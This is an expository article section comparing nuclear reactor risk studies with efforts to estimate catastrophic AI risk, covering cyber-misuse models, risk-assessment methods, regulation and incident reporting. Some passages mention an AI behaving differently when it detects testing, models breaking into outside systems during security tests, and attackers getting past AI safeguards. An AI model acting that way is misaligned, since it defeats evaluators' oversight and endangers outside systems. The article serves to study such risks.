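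## Attempts to estimate catastrophic AI risk by the same methods

Since 2025, a few researchers have tried to apply methods similar to those of the reactor studies to AI systems. The Vogtle team spent more than a decade modeling one plant as it stood in 2012, while an AI system's abilities can change within months. The most detailed of the AI studies covers nine kinds of cyberattack and relies mostly on opinion. It gives no overall frequency for AI catastrophes comparable to the one WASH-1400 gave for core melts.

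Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, divide risk modeling into scenario building, which traces the steps from a source of danger to the harm, and risk estimation, which attaches likelihoods and amounts of harm to those steps. They found that most AI work does only one of these. For example, developers test whether a model can find software flaws, but a test score does not measure how often anyone will be harmed. This is a little like knowing how much iodine a reactor core holds but not how often it would escape.

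### Likelihoods in bands

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, offer a general method, "PRA for AI", with a workbook for applying it:

1. Assessors go through a list of the system's "aspects": its capabilities, its knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. They look for harm from what the system does well and from what it does badly.
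2. They trace pathways forward from these aspects to possible harms, and backward from harms to causes, much as event trees and fault trees do.
3. They place each pathway in a band for severity and a band for likelihood, and write down their evidence and assumptions.
4. The workbook combines the results into a report card.

One suggested formula multiplies three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone then misuses it, and that harm follows. With invented values of 0.5, 0.02 and 0.1, the product is 1 in 1,000. If the last two values could each be wrong by a factor of ten either way, the product could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. That range reflects the uncertainty in the inputs, but it would rarely settle whether a company should release a system.

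### Nine models of cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues go further in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) and calculate expected losses in dollars. They multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. They calculate the chance of success by multiplying the chances of completing each step of an attack, such as getting into a network and moving around inside it.

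They first estimated each factor for attackers without useful AI, from incident data, case studies and expert review. They then asked how the factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular task from one of two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) or BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities).

Nine of the 43 experts approached agreed to take part, and they covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. That scenario alone required about 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons. For the other eight scenarios, the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts.

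The AI of October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, top-level state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Claude's stated reason for the decreases was that clumsy AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But Claude also gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the ones it started from. Narrowing a skewed range lowers its average, so part of the apparent fall in risk came from how Claude expressed its uncertainty.

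On the scenario that both estimated, Claude's probabilities were within 6 percent of the experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower, and the experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times Claude's. Closer agreement would not have shown that either set of estimates was right, because no record connects benchmark scores with the success of real attacks.

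Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers could get around any safeguards and that defenders would not improve. Both assumptions raise the estimate. They did not include entirely new kinds of attack, which lowers it. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to compare this approach with a rival that uses a Bayesian network to judge whether a threat has crossed a set threshold. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which the probability of each factor depends on others. It can include defenders, but it quickly becomes unwieldy. A factor with three yes-or-no causes needs probabilities for 8 combinations, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. A standard network also cannot represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other. The report's comparison is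 only theoretical, so it cannot show whether the two methods would give similar answers about the same threat.

### An event tree for one kind of misuse

Every number in this example is invented. Hacking groups in some country try to cause blackouts by attacking power companies, with help from AI.

| Step | Chance | Running total, per year | Basis for a real number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups make serious attempts | 20 a year | 20 | Expert judgment, helped by incident reports that miss many failed attempts |
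| The group gets an AI to help despite its safeguards | 0.5 | 10 | Measurable: testers can try to get around the safeguards |
| It breaks into the company's office network | 0.2 | 2 | Partly measurable: trials on copies of networks, with and without AI |
| It reaches the control equipment before anyone stops it | 0.05 | 0.1 | Expert judgment |
| It causes a regional blackout | 0.1 | 0.01 | Expert judgment |
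| It does the same to many companies at once, and the blackout becomes national | 0.1 | 0.001 | None yet |

A failure at most steps ends the attack, but a group that gets no help from AI can still go ahead, and in this example it breaks in 5 percent of the time. These groups add 0.5 break-ins a year, for a total of 2.5. Without AI there would be one a year, so AI multiplies the risk by 2.5.

Changing the last number from 0.1 to 0.01 or 1 changes the total by a factor of ten but leaves the 2.5 unchanged. The increase due to AI is therefore easier to estimate than the total, as long as AI affects only the break-in. That assumption is doubtful here because an AI that helps a group attack one company may well help it attack fifty. The last step is the one for which nobody has evidence.

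The steps can also be linked, like failures with a common cause. Suppose an attack has three steps, and experts think next year's AI is equally likely to give each step a 50 percent or a 1 percent chance of success. The average for each step is 25.5 percent, and multiplying the three averages gives 1.7 percent. But an AI that is good at one step is probably good at the others. If all three steps always have the same chance of success, the correct figure is the average of 0.5³ and 0.01³, or about 6 percent. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models treat such factors as independent, and that this is rarely justified.

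### What governments have asked for

The European Union has gone furthest toward requiring estimates. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice has developers assess the probability and severity of each systemic risk they identify. The code calls for "state of the art" methods but does not define them, and assessments of probability and severity in other fields often use categories instead of numbers. Jackson and colleagues report that a California law, SB 53, requires developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish the results. Catastrophic risks are those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

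The EU has also commissioned risk models. The European Commission's tender notice, *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*, calls for risk models, scenarios and thresholds in five areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, harmful manipulation, and sociotechnical risks. The whole tender, which also covers tests and software, is worth €9.08 million, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* from the Future of Life Institute. WASH-1400 cost about $4 million in the 1970s, or more than $20 million in today's dollars.

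FAR.AI says in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) that it will lead the work on risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for three years. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, is developing the sociotechnical models.

Other official contracts are less closely related to estimating risk. A notice from Britain's technology ministry, DSIT (2025), records a payment of £63,542.92 to SaferAI, a Paris organization, to review the risk assessment methods of the UK's AI Security Institute. SecureBio (2026) mentions an earlier US government contract for biological threat evaluations, which test what a model can do. None of these documents requires a published estimate of how often an AI catastrophe will happen and how many people it will kill.

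### How far AI resembles a reactor

Reactor analysts also began with poor data and borrowed failure rates from coal plants and chemical works. Those plants used many of the same kinds of parts as reactors, such as valves, whereas the hacking puzzles used to test AI models differ more from real attacks on companies. Attackers and victims both hide what happened in real attacks, and as criminals come to use AI routinely, it gets harder to estimate what attacks would look like without it. AI researchers do have the advantage of being able to run the same model on the same task thousands of times.

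Analysts can list the possible failures of a reactor more completely than those of a general-purpose AI. They can work backward from a melted core, though they have still overlooked some accidents, whereas a general-purpose AI has no such single source of danger. The checklist in PRA for AI makes the search for failures more orderly but cannot show that it is finished. Workshop participants thought that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on risk, which can help people compare remedies but cannot show that a system is safe.

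AI models change faster than reactors. A leading model solved 12.5 percent of the tasks in Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, in May 2024, and a newer one solved 55 percent by October 2025. Partly for this reason, Murray and colleagues tie their estimates to benchmark scores, so that they can assess a new model from its score without repeating the study. The method stops working once AI can solve every task in the benchmark.

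A reactor accident also has a physical limit, because it can't release more radioactive material than the core contains. Some AI scenarios have a similar limit, such as the number of customers a power company has, but many do not. Murray and colleagues expect rare disasters to account for much of the average damage from some attacks, and experts find these cases hardest to judge.

Deliberate attacks are a bigger problem for the comparison. The main US reactor studies left out sabotage, but AI misuse consists entirely of deliberate acts. Attackers pick the weakest target and the best moment, so analysts cannot assume that failures are independent and multiply their probabilities. Ordinary cybercrime is frequent enough for analysts to count incidents, but they cannot do the same for rare attacks by governments.

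An AI may also behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it. If a pump starts 3,000 times in a row without failing, an engineer can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 starts. The same record from an AI supports that conclusion only if the AI acts the same way outside the test, and more tests of the same kind cannot show whether it does. Reactor analysts had a milder version of this problem with relief valves that nobody had tested under accident conditions, but testing a valve did not itself change how the valve behaved.

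Wisakanto and colleagues favor adapting PRA, but they compare AI to a control system that might spontaneously rewrite its own logic. A sceptic could conclude that very little of what was learned from reactors applies to AI. The usual reply is that reactor studies ranked a plant's weaknesses more reliably than they estimated its total risk, and that a ranking is enough to decide what to fix. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that two models can give different estimates of expected damage but the same best remedy.

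This reply is weaker for AI than for reactors. An attacker whose favorite route is blocked will move to the next one, whereas fixing a reactor's worst valve does not make its other valves more likely to fail. The rankings in the nine cyber models are also not yet reliable. The most important factor changed from one scenario to another, and some factors appeared to fall in the rankings because Claude's ranges were narrow. The sceptic's case is strongest for loss of control over AI, which has no historical record, and weakest for common crimes like ransomware.

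Another response is to rely less on probabilities. To certify that submarines will stay watertight, the US Navy's SUBSAFE program accepts only verifiable evidence, such as tests and measurements, and not probabilistic estimates. Touzet and colleagues found that submarines, nuclear power, aviation, finance and cybersecurity all combine fixed requirements with some use of probabilities. They want the same for AI, with proof of safety against the worst harms. They concede that nobody can yet provide such proof, so estimates are still necessary for now.

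### Could the 2026 incidents serve as precursors?

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. These incidents resemble the near misses that Oak Ridge used to estimate the frequency of core damage. They show that such break-ins can happen and which barriers failed, but they cannot yet be used to estimate a frequency.

The main missing figure is the number of times the same thing could have happened but did not. Suppose companies report four break-ins. The rate is 1 in 2,500 if they ran 10,000 comparable tests, but 1 in 2.5 million if they ran 10 million. Oak Ridge could at least count reactor-years. A rate from security tests also might not apply to ordinary use, because testers may switch off safeguards or ask the AI to attack something.

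Analysts would then need an event tree to estimate how likely each incident was to end in disaster. Even for the Browns Ferry fire, which happened at a well-understood plant and was recorded in detail, two teams' estimates differed by a factor of more than 100.

A useful report would have to give:

- the version of the AI, its tools and permissions, and which safeguards were on
- whether it was in a test or in ordinary use, and what people had asked it to do
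- how far it got, what stopped it, and how long it took anyone to notice
- how many similar runs took place without an incident

Every company would also need to use the same definition of a reportable incident, or the most careful companies would report more incidents and look more dangerous than the rest. The reports would need to be detailed, too. The precursor study underrated the 1977 accident at Davis-Besse because the plant's report lacked detail.

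Companies have reasons not to report, since a report may bring lawsuits or bad publicity. Workshop participants suggested legal protection for those who report in good faith and a neutral body to collect the reports. They modeled this on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which exists because airlines were reluctant to share data directly with their regulator. Legal protection should not cover the harm itself, or it would reward companies for reporting damage they could have prevented.

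### Who models, who audits and who publishes

There are three main options for who builds the risk models:

| Who builds the model | Closest reactor example | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers, while a regulator compares the results with set limits | The owners' studies of Zion and Indian Point | They know their systems and have records of how people use them | They benefit from low estimates |
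| A government, through contractors | WASH-1400 and NUREG-1150 | It can choose the questions and publish the answers | It depends on developers for information, and may want to reassure the public |
| Several independent groups, with a central body to compare their results | The two sets of earthquake curves in NUREG-1150 | Disagreements show which assumptions matter | It is slow, and governments and companies may press for mild conclusions |

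Touzet and colleagues describe a version of the first option in which independent experts act as auditors. Some workshop participants also wanted developers to produce the basic models and outsiders to challenge them. The history of reactor studies supports giving those outsiders real access, since government reviewers found important errors and omissions in the owners' studies of Zion and Indian Point.

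Jackson and colleagues say an organization should not provide services to a developer and later audit it, and suggest assigning auditors at random. The EU's AI Office planned a workshop for July 2026 on what independence and qualifications to require of outside evaluators, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

Finding enough independent reviewers may be difficult. SaferAI staff led the work on the cyber models and the five-industry comparison, and helped write the workshop report. SaferAI also belongs to the EU's weapons consortium and was the only bidder for the British review. None of this is improper, but the field is so small that it will often have to review its own work.

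Publishing a detailed model of an AI-assisted attack could help someone carry it out, a problem that reactor studies mostly avoided. Workshop participants therefore favored publishing the general findings and giving the details only to trusted technical bodies. They thought the structure of a model was often more useful to share than its numbers, and less sensitive. Outsiders who had only the structure could spot a missing branch, as Sandia did at Indian Point, but they could not check the total risk estimate.
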